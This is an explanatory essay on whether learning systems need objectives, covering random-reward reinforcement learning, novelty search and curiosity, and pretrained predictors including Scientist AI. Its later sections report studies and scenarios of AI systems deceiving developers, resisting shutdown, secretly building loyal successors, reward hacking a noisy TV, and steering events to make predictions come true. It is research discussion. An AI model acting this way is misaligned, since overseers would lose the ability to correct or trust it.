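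The contamination and clipping explanations are partly compatible. The model already assigns a high probability to a memorised answer, so Wu and colleagues themselves use the clipping argument to explain how random rewards could bring it out. The accounts differ over what training amplifies, with Shao and colleagues emphasising a way of reasoning and Wu and colleagues emphasising memorised answers.

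Another, simpler reason the model had so much room to improve is that its starting score of 49.4 per cent depended on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that it did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed wording and markers that developers put around a question. They conclude that most of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the level it could reach without the template. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of Latin filler text before each question, and the untrained model scored 68.8 per cent, only 2 points below its score after training on random rewards. Other meaningless prompts didn't always help, which suggests that the model is sensitive to its prompt in ways that nobody has explained.

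Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that when researchers say reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the improvement should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training. By that standard, a gain of 21.4 points over a badly prompted model is much less impressive.

### Algorithms that stay flat

If the true gradient is zero, an algorithm that estimates it without bias should go nowhere on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this as a diagnostic test, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared four algorithms:

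- RLoo, which scores each response against the average reward of the others in its group. Its estimate of the gradient is unbiased.
- REBEL, which approximates the *natural* gradient by fitting differences in reward.
- PPO, an older method from which GRPO takes its clipping.
- GRPO itself.

With random rewards, the training algorithms RLOO and REBEL left performance flat. They raised it only when the rewards were correct. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably with random rewards, but in no consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a run) and made it worse with another.

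Oertell and colleagues then ran a test without a language model, using a *two-armed bandit*, a task with only two actions. Both actions had the same average reward. The simple policy gradient did not favour either one. GRPO tended towards whichever action was more likely at the start, as expected from the calculation with A and B.

The bandit is the best evidence that the algorithm can supply a direction by itself, because there is no test to memorise and no habit of writing code. But it can't show how strong that tendency is in a model with billions of parameters. The split between seeds suggests that chance may matter more in the full experiment.

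A zero average gradient doesn't fully explain the flat runs, because an individual run can still drift, as the example with 400 steps shows. The steps must also be small or few enough that the random walk doesn't get far.

### Does clipping carry a useful signal?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged the clipping explanation. They ran the training several times with and without clipping, using Shao and colleagues' settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

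They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For typical settings, they calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The size comparison doesn't show that the correction is negligible. With random rewards, the large part averages zero, but the correction may not. Random pushes add up in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps. A steady push one seventeenth the size of the random ones would therefore match their combined effect after about 17² = 289 steps. The repeated runs are stronger evidence because they show that gains can occur without clipping.

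Chen and colleagues found that clipping consistently affects the policy's entropy, or unpredictability, which fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. For a policy with two actions and no clipping, they calculated that random rewards lower entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824, and raise it above that. A policy that already strongly favors one action therefore tends to shift toward more even probabilities unless something prevents it.

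Lower entropy didn't reliably mean better answers, since accuracy sometimes improved as entropy rose and sometimes as it fell. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions, taken from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Greater confidence helps a model only if it was mostly right to begin with.

Chen and colleagues proposed that random rewards help strong models. They trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before its updates grew out of control and its performance collapsed. With clipping, it made similar gains. A weaker Qwen mathematics model didn't improve, even though it may also have seen the test, so contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough for a gain. It is less clear from this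 comparison whether a model can gain without contamination, since they say that the Llama model's base and its teacher both showed signs of it.

Their explanation for the strong models counts the reward that correct responses lose to the coin. If n of the 16 responses in a group are correct, an accurate checker would give them a combined reward of

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{16}\right)$$

above the group's average, before GRPO's rescaling. That is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. Under coin tosses the expected amount is zero, so the strong model loses less. The random variation around zero is also smaller, which fits their observation that the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training. But the model loses less because it had less to gain from correct rewards in the first place. Its correct responses still receive an average push of zero, so the calculation explains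 why its training is smoother and doesn't explain why its accuracy would rise.

### The same responses, two learners

If the responses and rewards determined how much a model changes, two models trained on the same responses and rewards should change by similar amounts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with two checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining. The later one was trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, in a phase called *mid-training*.

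Mao and colleagues had two checkpoints each write a set of responses to arithmetic word problems, and assigned the rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. The problems were synthetic, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

| Responses written by | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
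| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both learners received the same responses with the same rewards, so the quality of the responses can't explain that difference. Something about the learner's starting state must matter, and Mao and colleagues describe it as ability the model has but doesn't yet use.

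The mean gain of 4.5 points, though, comes almost entirely from one of the 16 runs, which rose 66.5 points, from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7 points in the last row depend much less on a single run.

A low starting score also makes it easier for the average to rise. A model at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so a random walk could still raise the average. The difference between the checkpoints would still be interesting, because a random walk can evidently reach high-scoring behaviour from the later one but seems unable to from the earlier one.

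In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the prompt. They took a later mid-training checkpoint, with an accuracy of 20.5 per cent, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They trained 32 copies in each condition on coin-toss rewards and tested them on real problems.

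The best copy scored 68.5 per cent with the instruction, while every score recorded without it was between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The training contained no questions to answer and no information about what a right answer is, so the difference came from a few lines of instruction. These may have led the model to practise reasoning in steps, or just to give its answer in the required form, either of which would raise the score.

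Most of these figures are for the best run, and someone has to know the right answers to identify it. Choosing that run therefore adds information about correctness that the coin doesn't provide. The same issue arose with the random networks that balanced a pole in CartPole.

### What takes the reward's place?

When the reward carries no information, the result of training depends on the algorithm, the starting model and the prompt. The bandit isolates the effect of the algorithm, the two OLMo checkpoints isolate the effect of the starting model, and the random tokens isolate the effect of the prompt. In each case, training produced different results even though the reward was equally uninformative.

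Whether such a learner has an implicit objective depends on the algorithm. With an unbiased algorithm, the parameters drift without a preferred direction. Their squared distance from the starting point grows on average, as in any random walk, but that only indicates how far a run is likely to stray. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO with clipping made the model's responses more probable, and Chen and colleagues found that it steadily lowered entropy. The two groups disagree about accuracy, but both describe a learner that becomes more confident even though the reward does not favor confidence. Confidence is thus a reasonable candidate for its implicit objective.

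Training on a reward that carries no information raises accuracy in some models and lowers it in others. Researchers dispute what causes the gains. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, but Chen and colleagues saw gains without it. Wu and colleagues attribute them to memorised answers, which can't easily account for the gains that Mao and colleagues found on synthetic problems. Nobody has separated real improvements in reasoning from better formatting or recovery from a bad prompt across all these models. It is also unclear how many of the gains would remain if every experiment had enough runs to average out chance variation.

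Random rewards are a useful control, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include them when testing a new training method. A method that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points may have done no better than random rewards would.

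## Do novelty search and curiosity do without an objective?

Training on coin tosses keeps the reward but makes it uninformative. Some researchers have instead dropped the reward for the task and trained systems to do something new or surprising. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced the best-known method of this kind, novelty search, in 2008 and describe it as "abandoning objectives".

### How novelty search works

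In the main experiment of Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, a population of 250 small neural networks each steered a simulated robot through a maze. *Novelty search* improves such a population by repeating four steps:

1. Run each robot and describe its behaviour. In the maze, the description is just the place where the robot ends up.
2. Measure how far that description is from its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
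3. Add the behaviour to the archive if the distance is above a threshold.
4. Breed new networks from the ones with the largest distances, with small random changes.

The distance in the second step is the average over the k nearest neighbours μ:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped at positions 1, 2, 3 and 9 along a corridor. A robot that stops at 4 scores (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and one that stops at 12 scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6. Once 12 is in the archive, the next robot to stop there scores only (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5.

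Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selecting the robots that ended closest to the goal and with giving every robot a random score. Both of their mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it.

| Robots selected by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
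| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive, because following it leads to a dead end. They argue that ambitious objectives are often deceptive, since the intermediate steps to a solution need not resemble it. A two-legged robot selected for distance may learn to fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. Under novelty search, each way of falling soon stops being new, and eventually the robot has to stay upright to do anything different. In their walking experiment, robots evolved for novelty averaged 4.04 metres, and those evolved for distance averaged 2.88.

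The goal still played a part in the maze runs. A program checked whether each robot had reached it and stopped the run when one did, and the robots had sensors that showed its direction. All three versions had these aids, so they don't explain the gap between 39 and 4. But without the check, novelty search would have kept looking for new places to end up after a robot had reached the goal.

Novelty search also depended on the outer walls. With two of them removed, a robot could always score well by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and the search nearly always failed. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than pursuing an objective.

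### Is novelty a score like any other?

Novelty search has an objective if an objective is whatever quantity the training procedure uses to choose between systems. Lehman and Stanley score each robot's novelty, and selection favours the robots with higher scores. They distinguish their method from a random walk by saying that it "explicitly maximizes novelty".

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) answers the objection that novelty is itself an objective. In evolutionary computation, it argues, an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular part of the search space. What counts as novel depends on what the search has already found, so it keeps changing. The paper argues that calling both "objectives" hides a real difference.

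The corridor example supports this view. Stopping at 12 scored 6 and then 1.5, so the score doesn't give a fixed ranking of places to stop. Maximizing a score that keeps changing also need not produce lasting improvement in anything. Suppose the corridor has eleven cells and the archive holds only the latest stopping place. The most novel move is always to the far end, so the robot alternates between cells 1 and 11 forever. It earns the top score of 10 every time but keeps returning to the same state, as the weights did when they went round in circles. This search has a training objective but no implicit objective.

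*Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) argues that when novelty search keeps a permanent archive, its objective concerns the archive as a whole, and that people have been wrong to look for it elsewhere. The search favours no particular robot, but its distance score and threshold push towards an archive that leaves no large gaps in the space and whose points are not crowded together.

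Better coverage alone would be weak evidence of an objective, because adding a point to an archive never widens its gaps, so even a random search would improve coverage. Novelty search differs because it selects for coverage. If someone deleted the archive's record of one corner of the maze, and no current robot was there, robots that ended in that corner would score highly again and the search would return to it. A random search would not respond to the deletion. The uniform random policy failed a similar test, since it didn't learn to avoid dead ends even though it sometimes maximises entropy.

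Wiegand also reports that simplified versions of novelty search stop finding anything really new, even in an unbounded space. That result is less secure because the definition of good packing depends on the smallest distance between archived points, but the paper describes an estimate based on the largest, which measures how far the archive has spread.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022) agree in *Desperately Searching for Something* that novelty search has "meta-objectives", and they show that two of these, reach and evenness, can conflict. When they bred new points only from recent additions to the archive, the archive grew faster but tended to have holes in the middle. A designer has to decide how much reach to trade for evenness, even if nobody has said what the search is for.

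### How the description steers the search

In the theoretical paper *Novelty search*, Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues conclude that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. A designer can't sample that space directly, and can only choose a network's weights and then see what the robot does. Random weights wouldn't give the same even spread, because untrained networks produce some behaviours more often than others.

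Even coverage depends on how someone has described the behaviours, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of a maze robot described by the direction it finally faces. The robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. If the designer records its final position instead, the same search has to send robots through the corridors.

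Whether a spread is even depends on how the outcomes are described, a problem that Bertrand's chords also raised for the principle of indifference. Take an open floor with a radius of 10 metres around a goal. If robots' final positions are spread evenly over the floor, 1 per cent of them end within a metre of the goal. If their distances from the goal are spread evenly, 10 per cent do. Using distance therefore puts ten times as many robots near the goal, although neither description gives the goal more value than any other place.

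When Lehman and Stanley described robots in the hard maze by their distance from the goal, successful runs fell from 39 in 40 to 11 in 40. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found a useful passage could look the same as one in a dead end. Describing a robot's position coarsely did much less harm. Even a grid of four squares still led to solutions, because it grouped only neighbouring positions together.

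*Agent Spaces* (2021) therefore argues that the exploration and diversity that novelty search achieves depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. Lehman and Stanley accept part of this. They say that the measure must fit the domain, and they chose final position because what mattered was reaching a certain place. So their aim influenced the search through the description, though not through a score for success.

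Novelty search may also improve a property that its selection rule doesn't measure. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues took evolved controllers for a maze robot and a robot arm, made 5,000 randomly altered copies of each, and measured how much of the space of outcomes the copies reached. This potential for varied offspring rose and stayed high over 1,000 generations. They attribute this to crowded areas of the space continually losing value, which favours families of robots that change their behaviour easily. If they are right, varied offspring would be an implicit objective of the search, alongside the novelty score that its designers wrote.

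### Coverage, surprise and skills

In *reward-free exploration*, a reinforcement learning agent explores before it is given a task, so that it is ready for whatever reward comes later. One version maximises *state coverage*, defined as the entropy H(d), where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. This entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state.

Here too the result depends on how a state is described. Suppose a television in the first cell of the eleven-cell corridor shows one of 1,000 images at random at each step while the robot is there. If a state is just a cell, covering the states evenly means spending 9 per cent of the time at the television. If the image is part of the state, 1,000 of the 1,010 states are at the television, so under the best policy the robot spends 99 per cent of its time there.

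*Curiosity* methods reward surprise. The agent trains a model f to predict the next state, and its reward is the size of the error:

$$r_t=\lVert f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert.$$

The model learns to reduce this number while the policy learns to increase it, so the agent keeps moving to places where the model still predicts poorly. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents trained on curiosity alone learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario. The study suggests that this worked because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so in these games, seeking new things also tended to raise the score.

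Novelty search and curiosity don't always do without an objective. Suppose a curious agent is rewarded for prediction error, and a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, so every prediction is off by 0.5, while the error for anything predictable falls towards zero. The agent will eventually prefer the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, and the 2018 study tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to collect the maze's reward consistently.

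*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the agent at the television as reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners failed in the same way. Here the proxy is prediction error, and the designer wanted the agent to seek useful information. It is hard to see how curiosity could lack an objective if an agent can exploit it this way.

The usual remedies replace one score with another. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards improvement in the model rather than its error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract an estimate of the error that would remain after training, so pure noise yields almost no reward. In a small grid world with both predictable and random events, their agents learned faster and built more accurate models than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rare states.

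*Skill discovery* trains a single agent to behave in several distinguishable ways. The agent receives a label Z, which says which skill to use, and training maximises the *mutual information* between the label and the states S that the agent visits:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S).$$

The objective measures how much seeing the state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the skill. It can be high even when the skills are useless. With two equally likely skills, the maximum is ln 2. The agent reaches it if one skill goes to the left end of the corridor and the other to the right end. It also reaches it if one skill stays in the first cell and the other in the second, so the objective gives it no reason to go any further.

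### What counts as progress?

Researchers on *open-ended learning*, which aims at systems that keep developing without a fixed end point, still disagree about whether novelty is enough. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) says that a system rewarded for visiting rare states eventually visits all states equally often, and then its learning stagnates. It discusses rewarding *compression progress* instead, which is how much a model improves at encoding its data briefly. A system would then seek out whatever it can still learn to predict better, but someone has to choose the model's training objective before progress can be measured.

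Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, go further and bring reward back. An agent can keep producing behaviour that is new and that an observer can learn from, they argue, without getting better at anything. They measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn an average reward of ρ:

$$B_\rho=\inf\{\,I(\omega;A) : \mathbb{E}[r_\omega(A)]\ge\rho\,\},$$

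where ω stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the action. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over its rewards so far, grow in proportion to time.

A row of eight slot machines doesn't qualify, because it takes at most 3 bits to specify the best machine, however much else the agent learns. The paper's example of an environment that does qualify is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. The agent can always earn more by finding another one worth turning on, and it has to learn something new to do so.

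By this definition, a robot that wanders ever further outside a maze is not making progress. Lehman and Stanley had similarly conceded that a robot that merely ends somewhere new is underwhelming to a human observer. But their maze results don't depend on the definition of open-endedness. They concern whether a search can find a solution without being rewarded for approaching it, whereas Zhu and Van Roy ask what makes continued learning worthwhile.

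*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) addresses what could drive learning "when no fixed objective is adequate". It proposes measuring progress by whether a system builds a wider range of things from a smaller set of reusable parts. This measure doesn't mention a task, but a designer could still use it as a training objective.

### No task objective

A *task objective* ranks outcomes by how well they accomplish what the designer wants, such as reaching the goal or winning the game. Novelty search, curiosity, state coverage and skill discovery can all run without one. Each still has a training objective, and each can go wrong by scoring better on that objective in a way nobody wanted. It is therefore inaccurate to say these methods have no objective, because the only kind they can do without is a task objective.

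The systems these methods produce may still have no goal of their own. In novelty search, the objective belongs to the selection procedure, which compares each robot with the archive, and the robots have no access to the archive. The best walker that Lehman and Stanley evolved for novelty travelled 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best one evolved for distance. Its network had only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground, so the robot could not tell whether its gait was new.

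## Does a pretrained language model have an objective?

Pretrained language models are the last candidate for a learning system without an objective, after novelty search and curiosity. They are trained only to predict text, but they can also write code, argue and plan. If they lacked an objective, they would be by far the most capable systems without one.

### What the prediction loss settles

For each token in the corpus (the collection of training text), the model gives a probability q based on the tokens before it. The *next-token loss* is the average of −log₂ q, and it splits into two parts:

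$$L(q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here p is how often each continuation really occurs, and H(p) is the entropy of the text in bits. The other part, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from p. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The model can't change the entropy of a fixed corpus, so the divergence is the only part that training can reduce.

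Suppose that in the training corpus, "The Earth is" continues with "round" 90% of the time and with "flat" the rest of the time. A model that gives the two words equal probability has a loss of 1 bit, and one that matches the corpus has a loss of 0.47 bits, which is the entropy. A model that gives "round" a probability of 0.99 is closer to the truth about the Earth, but its loss is 0.68 bits, so training would push that probability down towards 0.9.

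The loss therefore sets a target, but that target is whatever the corpus contains. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay about models trained this way, says that a model that always had to be truthful would be worse at imitating Twitter celebrities and writing fiction. The loss also doesn't specify what should follow prompts that never occur in the corpus, which include most long prompts. The architecture and training procedure determine the model's output in those cases, partly through their bias toward simple answers.

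Designers also choose what the model has to predict. To continue "43 × 47 =" correctly, a model has to multiply. If the corpus lists the same facts in the form "2021 = 43 × 47", the model has to factorise, which is much harder for large numbers.

This choice is easiest to see in *contrastive learning*, a self-supervised method often used for images. A program makes two altered copies of each picture, and the model learns to turn each copy into a list of numbers, with similar lists for copies of the same picture and different lists for copies of different pictures. Suppose the pictures show a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. If the program repaints each copy in a random colour, colour can't help the model match the copies, so it learns to record shape. If the program instead crops each copy to a patch too small to show the outline, only colour helps. Nobody specified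 which property either model should record, but someone who later needs the other property may not find it in the numbers.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues showed in 2022 that models trained with the same alterations and the same loss can perform very differently on later tasks, depending on their architecture and training algorithm.

### A predictor and its characters

Conjecture calls a pretrained language model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. The characters may have goals, but the model predicts them all by the same rule, much as the same laws of physics apply to a person and a rock.

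To predict chess records well, a language model must predict that White and Black will each try to win. A model biased towards White, which predicted weak moves for Black, would have a higher loss. The model must also predict the players' blunders, and tokens that aren't moves, such as the year of the game. Conjecture's more general claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

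Perhaps the model has one goal after all, namely to predict well. Conjecture replies that an agent with that goal would try to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to do any of this, because its own output plays no part in the process. Compare the direction in which pretraining moves the parameters with the policy gradient:

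$$-\nabla L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{corpus}}\left[\nabla\log q_\theta(x)\right],\qquad \nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\left[R(x)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(x)\right].$$

Both rules make some texts more probable. In pretraining (left), the texts come from a corpus that stays the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning (right), the model writes the texts, and the reward R determines how strongly each one is reinforced. Under the left-hand rule, a model would gain nothing by steering towards easy text, because its next context comes from the corpus anyway.

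This argument covers only what training rewards. The CoinRun agent acquired a preference that its reward didn't require, and a language model might do the same. Conjecture allows for this by limiting the claim to models that have learned only to predict.

### From prediction to action

A pretrained model outputs only probabilities. A program generates text by drawing a token from them, adding it to the prompt and repeating. Pretraining doesn't use this loop, which can turn predictions into actions. Suppose a model predicts strong moves for White when a game record is headed "White wins". A program that writes that heading, draws White's moves from the model and plays them on a real board would tend to win. If the heading were "Black wins", the program would tend to lose, even though the model's parameters would be the same.

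*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. It argues that a language model is not goal-directed as a predictor, relative to its corpus, but that a surrounding program, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it so. In the chess example, the tendency to win belongs to the model, the heading and the loop together, so examining the model alone wouldn't show which side the system would favour.

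### When predictions change what they predict

In the loop, predictions affect the world because a program acts on them. Forecasts can also affect the world just because people read them, which changes what a low loss means.

Suppose a widely read model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the published probability is below one half, depositors stay calm and the real probability is 5 per cent. If it is higher, they panic and the real probability is 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would therefore both be exactly right, with a divergence of zero. But their losses differ, because the entropy is 0.29 bits in the calm case and 0.08 bits in the panic. The model's forecast can change the entropy part of its loss, which a fixed corpus would hold constant.

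Training on a fixed corpus ignores the effect of predictions on events, much as temporal-difference learning ignores the movement of its own target. But a developer could reintroduce this effect by releasing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest loss on real events. This would favour a version whose predictions start bank runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that an AI trying to maximise its long-term predictive accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable.

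### Scientist AI

The same paper proposes *Scientist AI*, the main current design for a capable predictor without goals. LawZero, a research organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works, is developing it. An ordinary pretrained model learns from human writing and may also learn to imitate human drives, so the long-term plan is to train a different kind of predictor from scratch.

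LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts a language model, which learns which words come next, with a new predictor that would learn how likely a statement is to be true. A program would first rewrite the training text to attribute each claim to its source. "The Earth is flat" would become "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim isn't. The predictor would treat the claim itself as an unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence. If flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, a next-token model would become more likely to predict "flat". Fornasiere and colleagues argue that, with attributed claims, the same pages would mainly teach the predictor about the people who write them.

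*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a training rule called *consequence-invariance*. The objective and every update must depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and nobody may choose between versions of the model by looking at what their predictions led to. This rule would forbid the procedure that favoured bank runs. Developers can use outcomes observed after release only as ordinary data for a later training run.

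The predictor must still give some answer about the bank. One suggestion from the 2025 paper is to have it predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That works for the bank if depositors who see no forecast stay calm, but it can give the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose hospitals have an 80 per cent chance of overflowing in an epidemic if no forecast is published, but publishing a forecast of 80 per cent would keep enough people at home to cut the chance to 30 per cent. The predictor would answer 80 per cent, and publishing that answer would make it wrong.

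Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the predictor, for each possible answer, what would happen if it gave that answer. If the risk of overflow falls in a straight line as the published figure rises, from 80 per cent at zero to 30 per cent at 80, then a forecast of 49 per cent is accurate once published. For the bank, 5 and 99 per cent would both be accurate, so a further rule has to choose between them. They suggest picking the answer that commits least about the future, which here is 5 per cent. The 2026 safety paper leaves the choice to a separate program whose criteria people can inspect, such as a preference for the safer result. Either way, a rule still selects the outcome, but it is now outside the predictor, where people can read it.

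Even without an incentive, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss, among predictors with random starting parameters. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

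The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. If it took 20 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of them all occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰. But we can't multiply the probabilities this way if the errors have a common cause. The simple random network in the corridor, for example, often reached the goal because it made the same choice in every cell. So whether R is small depends on how the architecture links the predictor's answers, not just on how many errors a plan requires.

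C depends on the training. Under consequence-invariance, training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, but the bound still assumes that it doesn't strongly favour them by coincidence. The 2025 paper adds that, under the prior it uses, hidden goals would make a theory longer and therefore less probable.

The guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, interactions between predictors, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the training text but gives no finished algorithm.

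### Objections to the design

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on an online forum, argues that even a perfect predictor could give dangerous advice. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The 2025 paper concedes that the risks of agents could return if people ask the system for plans. It proposes that, before anyone sees an answer, another copy of the system should estimate how much harm that answer could do.

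The critique also argues that a system that never acts can't reliably tell causes from correlations, which a scientist has to do. In the 2025 paper, people or simulations would run experiments that the system proposes and add the results to its data. The system would choose these experiments by training a separate generator to favour those likely to reduce uncertainty the most. That training objective is much like those of curious agents, so at least this part of the system wouldn't be indifferent to what happens next. By contrast, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a Scientist AI that wouldn't seek out new experiments, and would average over the theories that fit its existing data.

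According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics think the approach may be less technically solid than it sounds and could arrive too late because leading systems are advancing so fast. Bengio now believes developers could also turn the honest predictor into a capable agent and keep the safety guarantees.

### Four models that read different things about AI

The worry behind Scientist AI is that a model picks up dispositions from human text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with text about AI. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens each, using the same architecture and loss. The corpora differed only in their content about AI.

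The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, roughly 9 per cent of the main corpus, and repeated remaining documents to fill the gap. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI chooses a *misaligned* action, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown, while in the other it considers such an action and decides against it.

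The researchers then told each model that it was an AI, described a situation and offered it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to comply. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions, but none were written for another 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

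All the models then went through the same tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows their results after this tuning, with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices before tuning, main questions | Before tuning, textbook questions | After tuning, main questions |
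|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples added near the end | 6% | 4% | 14% |

The rows marked "near the end" come from extra models that were trained on synthetic documents only in about the last tenth of pretraining. These models got less than a tenth as much of this text as the others, yet before tuning, the text had a larger effect on them.

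Aligned examples had by far the largest effect among the four main models, and a gap of 25 points remained after tuning (34 against 9 per cent). More surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout did slightly worse than the ordinary one before tuning but clearly better afterwards. Ranking these two by their untuned answers would therefore have given the wrong order for the tuned models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to remove.

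Other evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. When Tice and colleagues trained their tuned models on another 728 million tokens of ordinary tasks, the differences largely remained. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the main models in Tice and colleagues' experiment were trained on, which may explain why the effect did not last.

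### What a choice between two answers measures

With two options, random guessing gives 50 per cent. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would also score 50. The ordinary model's 45 per cent is therefore weak evidence of an inclination to misbehave, since a model that often guessed or chose by position could get a similar score. The scores of 9 and 67 per cent are much harder to explain that way.

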